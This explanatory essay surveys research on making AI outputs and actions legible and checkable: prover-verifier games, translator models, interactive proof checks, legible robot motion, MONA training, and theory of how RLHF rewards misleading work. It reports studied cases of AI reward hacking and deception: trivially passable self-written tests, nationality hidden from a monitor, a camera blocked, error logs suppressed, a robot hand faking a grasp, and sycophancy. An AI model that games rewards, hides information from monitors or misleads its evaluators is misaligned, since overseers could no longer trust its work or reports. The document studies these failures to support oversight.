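To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no scratch paper or calculator. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, and together they made 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four people whose answers were no better than chance.

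The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put them at 80% for the model trained only on correctness and 60% for the one trained in the game. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the game raised accuracy half as much as training only on correctness did. If these figures are right, accuracy started at about 40%.

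| Prover | Problems solved | How well people judged its solutions in 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | about 40% (implied) | reliably |
| Trained only to be correct | about 80% | with nearly twice as many errors |
| Trained in the game | about 60% | about as well as before training |

The legibility tax in this experiment is therefore about 20 percentage points. The model trained in the game gets 40% of problems wrong, twice as many as the model trained only to be correct.

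Suppose, with invented rates, that people misjudge 10% of the game-trained model's solutions and 20% of the other model's, and that each rate is the same for right and wrong solutions. Approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9 for the first model and by 4 for the second, by the rule for updating odds in the previous section. The game-trained model starts at odds of 1.5 to 1, so 93% of its approved answers are right. The other model starts at 4 to 1, so 94% of its approved answers are right. At these rates, the model that is harder to read would give a user slightly more reliable approved answers, and more of them, so easier checking would not make up for the 20 points of lost accuracy.

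On harder problems the result can reverse. With the same error rates, if the game-trained model solved 40% of problems and the correctness-trained model solved 50%, 86% of the game-trained model's approved answers would be right, compared with 80% of the other model's. We have some reason to take this case seriously, because people's judgement of the correctness-trained model worsened most on problems it could not reliably solve.

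The size of the tax also depends on how the researchers ran the comparison. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable, and they say they know no principled way to choose the stopping point. Long solutions are also especially hard to judge in 45 seconds, and a reader with ten minutes might have found the same text tedious but possible to judge. The results date from 2024 and cover a single set of grade-school problems, which are much easier than the research mathematics that models now produce. The 20 points are therefore evidence that a tax can exist, but not an estimate of its size for a current system.

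### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their design exaggerated the loss of accuracy. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write simply may have limited how it could solve the problem. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to write up the solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's rough working and rewrites the working for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's final answer, even if it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it has to argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the right one so that it can avoid it.

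Kim and Lee also analyse an ideal version of this game, in which the verifier fixes its strategy first and the translator then responds as well as it can. They prove that at equilibrium, where neither can improve its reward, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct restatement and rejects every wrong solution. However, the proof assumes that the verifier's possible strategies include a perfect one. That is a lot to assume about a weak reader, because a developer wants to find out whether such a reader can tell right from wrong.

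In the experiment, the solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 school problems, accuracy was as follows:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's rerun of the original game | 22.3% |

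The measured loss of accuracy falls from 34.7 percentage points in the rerun to 0.1 with the translator. Most of this improvement is unsurprising, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it. "Faithful" here means only that the two final answers match, which they did 99.8% of the time. The translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a completely different argument and still count as faithful.

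The 34.7 points are also a poor estimate of how much the original game reduces accuracy. Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and a modified reward, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed things up. They also point out that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

The translator shows that a developer can add a readable explanation without retraining the model that finds the answers, but it is less clear whether the explanation is easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee did not test the explanations on people, but they judge from samples that the text became shorter and better structured.

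Even a very good translator can't provide a short explanation where none exists. Suppose a solver reports that a school can't fit its classes into the available rooms. If a valid timetable existed, anyone could check it in a few minutes, but showing that there is none may require going through an enormous number of arrangements. A translator can describe that search more clearly, but it can't shorten it unless it finds a neater argument that the solver missed. Kirchner and colleagues mention another kind of case, in which people recognise faces easily but struggle to say how they know whose face it is.

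When a problem has no short solution, the reward could favour a short argument that leaves out the difficult part, provided the verifier accepted it. Kim and Lee's problems don't test this, since every school word problem has a short solution.

### Easy to accept or easy to check

A solution is easier to check if readers get better at telling whether it is right or wrong. A confident tone, tidy numbered steps and familiar phrases make both right and wrong solutions easier to accept, so a solution can be easy to accept without being easy to check.

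In one of Kim and Lee's samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator states that 42 books were borrowed yesterday, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and answers 168 without writing down the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and answers 126. The steps don't show which answer is right, so the reader has to go back to the question, notice that it is about the total, and add the numbers herself. The early version of the faithful solution was wordy, but it included the addition. This is a single sample, but it shows that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how easy it is to check.

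The reward may even encourage convincing mistakes. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator's task is to restate a wrong answer. Kim and Lee subtract reward if the verifier rates the restatement more convincing than average, but they subtract more, a flat 2 points, if the verifier rates it less convincing. They compare only four restatements at a time, so a score can't be more than about 1.7 above the average, and the penalty for being convincing stays below 2. The translator therefore gets the most reward for a wrong answer by making the text slightly more convincing than average. The solver is wrong 43% of the time, so this case is common.

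Kirchner and colleagues' human trial is better evidence because its contractors judged wrong solutions as well as right ones, so a model could not seem legible just by getting people to approve its solutions. But the researchers report average accuracy, which doesn't show the false positive rate. If half the solutions were right, 80% accuracy could mean that people approved 80% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, or 95% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones.

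The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. According to the abstract, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work as training went on. That result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. The researchers call their own pilot potentially flawed.

They also ran a version of the game without roles, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%. Training the verifier on the resulting solutions made it somewhat harder to exploit but did not clearly improve how well people could judge the solutions (again in the pilot). Rewarding the prover only for acceptance is not enough to produce checkable answers. The original game works better because it repeatedly searches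 for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts and then trains the verifier on them.

This protection has limits. The researchers trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using several different rewards. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable until the fourth round. A longer or different attack might have succeeded against either.

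### Checks that do not depend on being convinced

A user can get a firmer guarantee if she chooses the checks herself. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model responds. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence.

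The maintainer of the online shop could do such a check by picking an order at random from last year's records and recalculating its total. If the new code gets 1% of orders wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen orders all come out right is about 5%, however the agent explains its code. But a bug that affects one order in 100,000 would almost certainly go undetected.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error, which earlier theory mostly ignored. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If the maintainer works by hand, gets one calculation in 200 wrong and rejects the code at the first mismatch, correct code passes all 300 checks only 22% of the time. So the checks have to be easy for a person as well as informative. The paper's theory specifies how easy, but its experiments use a model in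 place of the person. In two stress tests, that model rejected most of the deliberately wrong defences.

A verifier also needs subject knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which introduced the setup for those experiments, reported its strong results on chemistry and physics questions, where the verifying model had enough knowledge to keep raising objections over many rounds.

### Harder tasks and the missing human trials

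Kim and Lee's rerun appears to be the only published reproduction of Kirchner and colleagues' game, and it also used school problems. The nearest evidence from harder tasks comes from Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They took 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. They gave weaker models the opening part of each one and recorded how often those models could finish the problem correctly. They didn't train any models to be legible.

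More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. This fits the idea of a legibility tax, but there are clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third for helpfulness, though their reasoning was long and often repetitive.

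Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether the reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the weak models did this better when the reasoning came from a model that scored well for helpfulness. In science, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. The researchers attribute this to missing knowledge, since a weak model can redo a line of algebra but can't work out a chemistry fact it never learned. If that is right, clearer steps can only help a reader outside her field so much, whether a prover or a translator writes them.

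It may be possible to train for this kind of helpfulness without losing accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning at a random point, passes it to another model, and adds a reward if the second model reaches the right answer. According to Roytburg and colleagues, the method made models more capable, but the work did not show any effect on legibility.

None of these later experiments measured how well people would do. Recent human studies have focused on what to show the reader. For example, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tests different ways of showing 125 undergraduates solutions with planted errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), people judge answers to mathematics questions with and without an explanation. No one seems to have repeated the 2024 trial on harder problems, or tested a translator's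 explanations on people.

A new trial would also need different participants. The contractors in 2024 could presumably have solved most of the school problems themselves with enough time, so the 45-second limit only simulated a gap in ability. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) argues for studying people who know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to verify the answer themselves.

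## Requiring actions and decisions that people can follow, and the efficiency it costs

People who work beside a machine often have to understand what it is doing while it is still acting. If a better explanation would come too late, the machine has to act in a way they can follow, which may be less efficient. In robotics, engineers can measure the lost efficiency as extra distance travelled.

### Paths that reveal a robot's goal

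Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table, and two objects are left. The sooner the person can tell which one the robot is reaching for, the sooner she can pick up the other. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, which is usually the most direct path. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. The two can conflict, because a direct path may look much the same for both objects until the robot has nearly arrived.

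Their model of the observer assumes that people expect others to act efficiently. For each possible goal, the observer asks how many moves the robot will have wasted if it now goes there by the shortest way. If all goals seemed equally likely at the start, then

*probability of a goal = e^(−moves wasted for that goal) ÷ the sum of the same term over all goals*

For example, a robot on a grid moves one square at a time. Its goal is four rows up and two columns to the right, and another possible goal is four rows up and two columns to the left. If it first goes up, it has wasted no moves towards either goal, so the observer's probability for the right-hand goal stays at 0.50. If it first goes right, it has wasted no moves towards the right-hand goal but two towards the left-hand one (the step itself and the step back), so the probability rises to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. Both routes take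 six moves, so in this case the robot can make its goal more legible without any extra moves.

If a cabinet fills the two columns to the right of the robot in all three rows between the start and the goals, the robot can still reach its goal in six moves by going straight up and turning right at the top. To show its goal early, it has to go right three columns, up four rows and back one column, which takes eight moves, a third more.

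The legibility score of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal along the way, with earlier moments weighted more heavily. In this table, the weights fall steadily to zero at the last move, and the observer can't see the cabinet:

| Route to the right-hand goal | Moves | Probability after the first move | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then right | 6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Right, then up (no cabinet) | 6 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
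| Right, round the cabinet | 8 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

To choose between such paths, a planner can maximise

*legibility − λ × path cost*

where λ sets the price of a move. The long way round gains 0.43 in legibility for two extra moves, so it wins if λ is below about 0.2. Nothing in the mathematics gives the right value of λ. That depends on how much an early guess is worth to the person at the table.

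Without such a penalty, the optimisation can exaggerate a robot's path without limit. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa show that a robot with two possible goals can always raise its score by swinging further out. They therefore capped the path cost and tested seven paths, from the direct one to a very wide curve, on 297 people. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which goal it was heading for. Moderate curves did significantly better than the direct path, but raising the cap to eight times the best value brought no further gain.

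In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and then guessed the robot's goal. They were more confident about the moderate curve than about either extreme, and those who saw the widest curve were more likely to think the robot was heading for neither goal. The formula divides all its probability among the listed goals, so it can't represent that possibility, and a robot that scores perfectly on it may look broken to the people around it.

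The surroundings also limit how clearly a robot's path can show its goal. If three goals lie side by side, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, since veering to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. A legible path may also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, a drawback that the extra distance travelled doesn't measure.

Motion that people can follow may make up for some of the efficiency it loses. In her thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. Her results suggest that such motion improved their joint performance as well as people's trust and comfort. If a robot's movement took two seconds longer but let its partner start five seconds earlier, the team would lose no time overall.

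### Observers who know less than the planner

The figures in the table are for an observer who can't see the cabinet. An observer who can see it learns nothing from the robot's first step to the right, because both goals are then seven moves away. The probability she assigns to the robot's actual goal stays at 0.50 after that step and rises to 0.88 after the next, and the score for the whole path falls from 0.96 to 0.84. The robot has to estimate what the observer knows before it can tell which path she will find legible.

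Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, make this estimate an explicit part of planning. In their example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that are missing from the commander's map, so a detour around rubble could look to her like a turn towards another room. The robot judges how legible a route is on its estimate of her map, and how efficient it is on its own map. The route it chooses is less efficient and even crosses some of the obstacles, but on her map it leads more clearly towards the right room.

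If an observer's picture of the task differs too much from the robot's, she may still find its route hard to follow. Persiani and Hellström suggest that the robot may then have to explain the differences to her, which their method doesn't cover. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans paths for situations with several observers, including some with limited visibility.

Persiani and Hellström also extended the idea from paths to plans made of separate actions, such as loading a lorry or stacking blocks. Their program generates up to 200 plans that reach the goal. For each plan, it estimates step by step how well an observer could pick out the true goal from four candidates, then subtracts a penalty for length and chooses the best plan. The following averages are for observers who see every action, with legibility measured by the method's own score:

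| Type of task | Legibility gain, no length penalty | Plan length, no length penalty | Legibility gain, small penalty | Plan length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32× | 1.10× | 1.26× | 1.10× |
| Kitchen | 1.43× | 1.26× | 1.16× | 1.11× |
| Logistics | 3.08× | 3.21× | 1.43× | 1.17× |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44× | 6.24× | 1.24× | 2.54× |
| Moving on a grid | 1.03× | 1.35× | 1.00× | 1.22× |
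| Intrusion detection | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× |

The efficiency lost for a given gain in legibility clearly varies between tasks. In the campus tasks, a plan 10% longer was about a third more legible, but on the grid a plan 35% longer was barely more legible. Some of the large gains are also suspect. In logistics and block stacking, the program raised the score by repeating loops of actions, much as the unrestricted robot could by swinging further out. Persiani and Hellström didn't test their plans on people, so we don't know whether such loops would make a plan easier to follow.

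A coding agent faces a similar choice. In the online shop example, opening the failing test is like the robot's move straight up, because it fits both an honest repair and a shortcut. If the agent next worked out by hand what four notebooks should cost, the maintainer would have better evidence of an honest repair, but the work would take one more step. This works only if the agent isn't trying to mislead her, since an agent that planned to take the shortcut could do the same calculation for show. Dragan's thesis applies the same formalism to deceptive motion, in which a robot uses its model of the observer to hide its goal.

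### Accuracy and interpretability in decisions

Many AI systems score loan applications or rank posts in a social media feed rather than move or carry out plans. The people affected want to know what the system will do with their case. Researchers have long assumed that such decisions involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, meaning how easily people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. A short list of rules is easy to follow but may miss patterns that a large neural network picks up. On this view, a bank that insists on such rules will make more bad loans.

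Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that there is often no such trade-off for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

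Her explanation is that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple. Finding a simple one can take much more work than training a standard complex model, but the developer may not have to give up accuracy. People who can read the model may also notice and correct errors in the data, which could make the final system more accurate. The argument is much weaker for images, sound and text, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody has written a short list of rules that a computer could use to review a contract.

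Even a complex model may be predictable, according to Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They argue that what matters is whether people can form a simple idea of what an algorithm does, however complicated its internal workings. People can predict how a neural network will sort pictures of cats and dogs without knowing any of its weights. The researchers propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

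- It is available, which means that its concept readily comes to mind.
- It is compact, so that people can treat its behaviour as one idea.
- It is aligned, in the sense that people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

To test this, they randomly assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Participants saw a ranked feed but no description of the algorithm. They practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback, and then were tested without it. They were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all the conditions and 54% for the others, where guessing would give 50%. Even the hardest algorithm to predict that met all the conditions had higher accuracy (79.6%) than the easiest that failed one (61.6%).

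The complexity of a ranking rule had surprisingly little effect on whether people could predict its results. People could predict how posts would be ranked by writing quality, as rated by the language model GPT-4o. They did far worse when the ranking used a simple measure, the share of a post's punctuation that was commas, because hardly anyone thinks to look for that.

The experiment is a weaker test than its clean split suggests. The researchers decided for themselves which algorithms met the conditions, and they made some of the algorithms unpredictable by adding random noise. Also, 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly even though their idea of the algorithm matched it poorly or not at all. For example, someone who thinks a feed ranks posts by retweets will predict well if it actually ranks them by likes, because posts with more likes usually have more retweets,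 but she will be wrong whenever the two give different rankings.

Still, Popowski and colleagues make a good case that a developer needn't always choose a simpler model to get predictable behaviour, and can instead have a powerful model pursue a goal that users recognise. But this limits which goals the developer can choose. A feed that balances likes, factual content and toxicity in a complicated way may be better for its users than one that ranks by a single familiar quality, but participants could not predict such a feed. The limit matters most when a system is valuable because it has found something people have no concept for yet.

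### Strategies that people would not have approved

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. If AlphaGo had needed an expert's approval for each move, it would probably have had to play a different move.

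Such a move is easy to defend afterwards in Go, because the rules define exactly who has won. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that most work has no such perfect measure of success. If a company's AI system gets a high score with a strategy that nobody understands, the strategy may be one that people had never discovered, or it may be a bad one that took the system into unfamiliar situations where the score is wrong. People can't be relied on to notice that they are in this position, let alone work out which explanation is true.

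One response is to teach people what the system has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts in its network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a position. They defined a concept as a direction in these activations that uses as few of them as possible and corresponds to a particular plan over several moves. To find concepts, they used both the network and the part of AlphaZero that looks ahead through possible moves.

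The researchers then kept only the concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept was new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and teachable if it helped another AI agent that had no prior knowledge of it. For each remaining concept, they picked chess positions that illustrated it and turned them into puzzles.

In one of these positions, most players would continue their attack on the kingside by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. A grandmaster who expects the attack to continue might not consider the queen move.

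Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to find the right moves in such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then tested again. They found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans and didn't just remember them. The researchers gave the players no explanation in words and relied on their ability to generalise from examples.

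So people can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered. However, the study had only four players, and practice with this kind of puzzle could explain part of their improvement. They were also among the best players in the world, and a strong club player might have learned much less. Because the filter removed concepts that another AI agent couldn't learn, we can't infer from the result what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts the study among the work on model internals with a demonstrated practical use, which they say is a small part of the field.

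Experts need time to learn from AlphaZero, but it doesn't have to play weaker moves to teach them, whereas a system that makes its motion legible gives up some efficiency. A company may see little reason to pay for the experts' time if the system's results are already reliable. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that understanding is worth having even then, because people have to decide what they want and what the system should work on next. They acknowledge that learning consumes resources, and they support their proposal with hypothetical cases rather than measurements.

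### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind change how the system is trained instead of teaching people to understand what it can do. Their training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), discourages the system from learning long plans that its overseer would not have thought good in advance.

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. If an agent's first step makes a high reward possible ten steps later, training strengthens that first step, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA cuts this link and puts a person's judgement, or that of a model trained to predict it, in its place:

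*ordinary RL: credit for a step = its own reward + expected rewards from later steps*

*MONA: credit for a step = its own reward + the overseer's approval of the step*

The overseer approves each step based on how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turned out. The agent can therefore still learn to make long plans, but only by relying on the overseer's foresight.

Suppose the shop's agent has to write tests for the pricing function and then write the function itself. It could write three correct tests for orders of three notebooks in different colours, all of which come to $4.97. A function that always returns 4.97 would then pass. Or it could test orders with different totals, which are harder to satisfy. With invented numbers, the test-writing step would receive the following credit:

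| Tests | Reward for correct tests | Expected reward for the code | Overseer's approval | Credit under ordinary RL | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All totals $4.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Different totals | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Ordinary RL favours the useless tests, while MONA favours the useful ones without the overseer having to spot any cheating. If she approved neither set, both would receive 1.0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the easy tests.

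Farquhar and colleagues ran almost this experiment with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The model earned reward first for writing valid and correct tests, then for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned high reward in training, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote much better code, so a developer who looked only at training reward would have picked the worse model.

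In the second environment, the same kind of model rewrote loan applications, then decided whether to accept them. The applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked the model's notes for any mention of it. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide the nationality in its notes in a form the monitor missed, then used it to decide. MONA removed the incentive to do this because the reward for a good decision no longer reinforced the notes that led to it. In the third environment, a simple grid, an agent moved blocks under a camera. It learned to block the camera's view so that it could score twice under ordinary RL, but not under MONA.

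These agents already received a separate reward for each step, so scoring the steps is not enough by itself. A model can earn the full reward for every step and still learn to use early steps to make later ones easier. Reward hacking over several steps could also return when Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on what happened after the step. Approval based on better foresight produced better agents, though even quite noisy foresight could work well.

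MONA can't prevent a model from earning a high score with a single bad action, such as telling a user what they want to hear. The model also still has an incentive to make the overseer think that a step will turn out well, and it may pursue a misleading plan for reasons unrelated to this stage of training.

Its main drawback is that the agent won't learn strategies that are excellent but incomprehensible, because the overseer can't give a step extra credit for later turning out to be brilliant. A Go program trained this way would be unlikely to learn move 37 unless its overseer could already see why it was good. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could put far more effort into their judgements than a quick rating takes, for example by using prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects. Teaching overseers could also help. A grandmaster who has learned AlphaZero's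 idea of regrouping on the queenside might approve the queen move that she would once have rejected.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was limited and the lost performance might not be worth it. They meant it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. Their experiments give little evidence of how much performance those systems would lose. The two environments with language models had only two steps each, and the third, which was longer, was a toy grid. None of them contained a brilliant strategy that the overseer would have rejected, so the experiments could not measure the loss from missing such strategies.

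## Checking whether being judged teaches a system to mislead

Even under MONA, a model can get a higher reward by making a step look better to its overseer than it is. All training on people's judgements has this weakness, and some researchers expect such training to teach capable systems to mislead their judges. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is, and the most direct test on people had serious flaws.

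### How approval could reward misleading work

An evaluator rewards an output based on what she believes about it, and some features improve her opinion without improving the work. Training reinforces highly rated outputs whatever the reason for the rating, so it makes those features more common along with the useful ones.

Each part of this argument can fail. If a test covers everything that matters, the evaluator's beliefs will hardly differ from the truth. A careful evaluator leaves fewer features to exploit. Training can reinforce only what the model produces, so if the model can do honest work and that work scores at least as well as misleading work, training may mostly produce honest work.

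### The best-looking of 100 outputs

Suppose the online shop's agent writes 100 versions of a change and the maintainer keeps the one she rates highest. Her rating is the true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed around an average of 0. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of *s*. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and quality and error contribute to that excess in proportion to their variances. For the version she keeps,

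*expected quality = 2.51 ÷ √(1 + s²)*

*expected error = 2.51 × s² ÷ √(1 + s²)*

| Standard deviation of the error | Expected rating | Expected quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

When quality and error have the same standard deviation, error makes up half of the chosen version's rating on average. She was still right to choose by rating, because a version picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. When the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, choosing by rating gains her less, and error makes up four-fifths of the rating on average.

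So people who select the best-looking work will overrate it even when nobody has deceived them. The maintainer's errors here are random, and nothing in the versions caused them. If a colleague with independent errors of the same size rated the chosen version, her average rating would be 1.8 instead of 3.5.

For this to become deception, the system must at least be able to influence the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version in 50 contains a false comment saying that the code follows the accounting rules, and that the comment adds 10 points to the maintainer's rating whatever the quality of the code. If she chooses from 10 versions, the expected quality of her choice is about 0.9, compared with 1.1 if no version had the comment. If she chooses from 100, it is about 0.6, compared with 1.8. Having more versions to choose from now gives her a worse result, because there is an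 87% chance that at least one of the 100 has the comment, and when one does, she almost always chooses a version with it. If training then makes the agent write more like the versions she chooses, the comment will soon be common. A second opinion from a colleague may not help, since the colleague could believe the same comment.

Showing that an agent intends to mislead takes further evidence. An agent could write the comment only because similar comments scored well, without representing what the maintainer believes. If the agent left the comment out for readers who would not be misled by it, that would be better evidence of intent, but even that could be a learned response to certain cues.

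### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when an evaluator sees only part of what an agent did. In their model, the evaluator knows what she wants but has to guess what happened from what she can see, such as a log. She compares two logs by the average value of the behaviour that could have produced each one. The training algorithm is built on the false assumption that she saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximise this apparent value instead of the true value.

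For any way of behaving, overestimation is the average amount by which the evaluator rates what happened too highly, counting cases where she doesn't as zero. Underestimation is the same for ratings that are too low. It follows that

*apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation*

Suppose that no behaviour is both truly best and best in the evaluator's eyes. Moving from the behaviour that is truly best to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the gap between them grows. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that RLHF must lead to at least one of them under these conditions, assuming that a given situation always looks the same to the evaluator. They define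 deception as any systematic creation of false beliefs for a purpose other than truth, so it doesn't require intent.

In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards. It can add an instruction that hides error messages. A visible failure loses 5 points, and a hidden one loses 6 if we deduct an extra point for hiding it. But after a hidden failure, the log looks as if the agent had installed the driver and stopped there, which loses no points. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a log like this comes from a hidden failure, she counts it as a loss of only 3 points, so the agent scores better by hiding the error. It would score better by leaving the error visible only if she were more than 83% sure that such a log came from a hidden failure.

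The example of overjustification has an agent that installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. A successful installation of NumPy normally leaves no message, but the agent can switch on a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Success is worth 5 points and failure costs 1. Suppose that half the attempts succeed and that a long log after a success costs 1 point. The evaluator's view then depends on how likely she thinks it is that silence means success:

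| What the agent does about NumPy | True value | Apparent value if she trusts silence 10% | Apparent value if she trusts silence 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs it quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs it with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't install it | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A suspicious evaluator trains the agent to produce long logs that she doesn't want, which is overjustification. If she is trusting, the agent learns to do nothing and get credit for an installation it never made, which is deceptive inflation. The quiet installation doesn't look best at any level of trust in between, because doing nothing produces the same silent log without risking a visible failure. Telling evaluators to be more sceptical therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

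A better remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the evaluator can see and how she interprets it. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, while a version with this information produced it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to determine what she wanted. Developers would also have to find out what each evaluator believes, which is hard in a complicated environment.

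The theory assumes that the evaluator never fully learns how the agent behaves. If she knew exactly how it tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average, and the agent would have no systematic error to exploit. Real evaluators do learn to spot some tricks, so the damage a trick does depends partly on how quickly they notice it.

### A robot hand and flattering answers

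The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes agents trained on people's choices between short clips of the agents' behaviour. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

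This is a very simple case of deceptive inflation, and nobody would suggest that the hand intended it. It was easy to fix because somebody noticed it. Cases that nobody noticed would not appear in such a report, so the known examples are probably easier to detect than the typical one.

In language models, the most studied case is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to favour responses that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic response above a correct one, and optimising against the reward models sometimes made responses less truthful.

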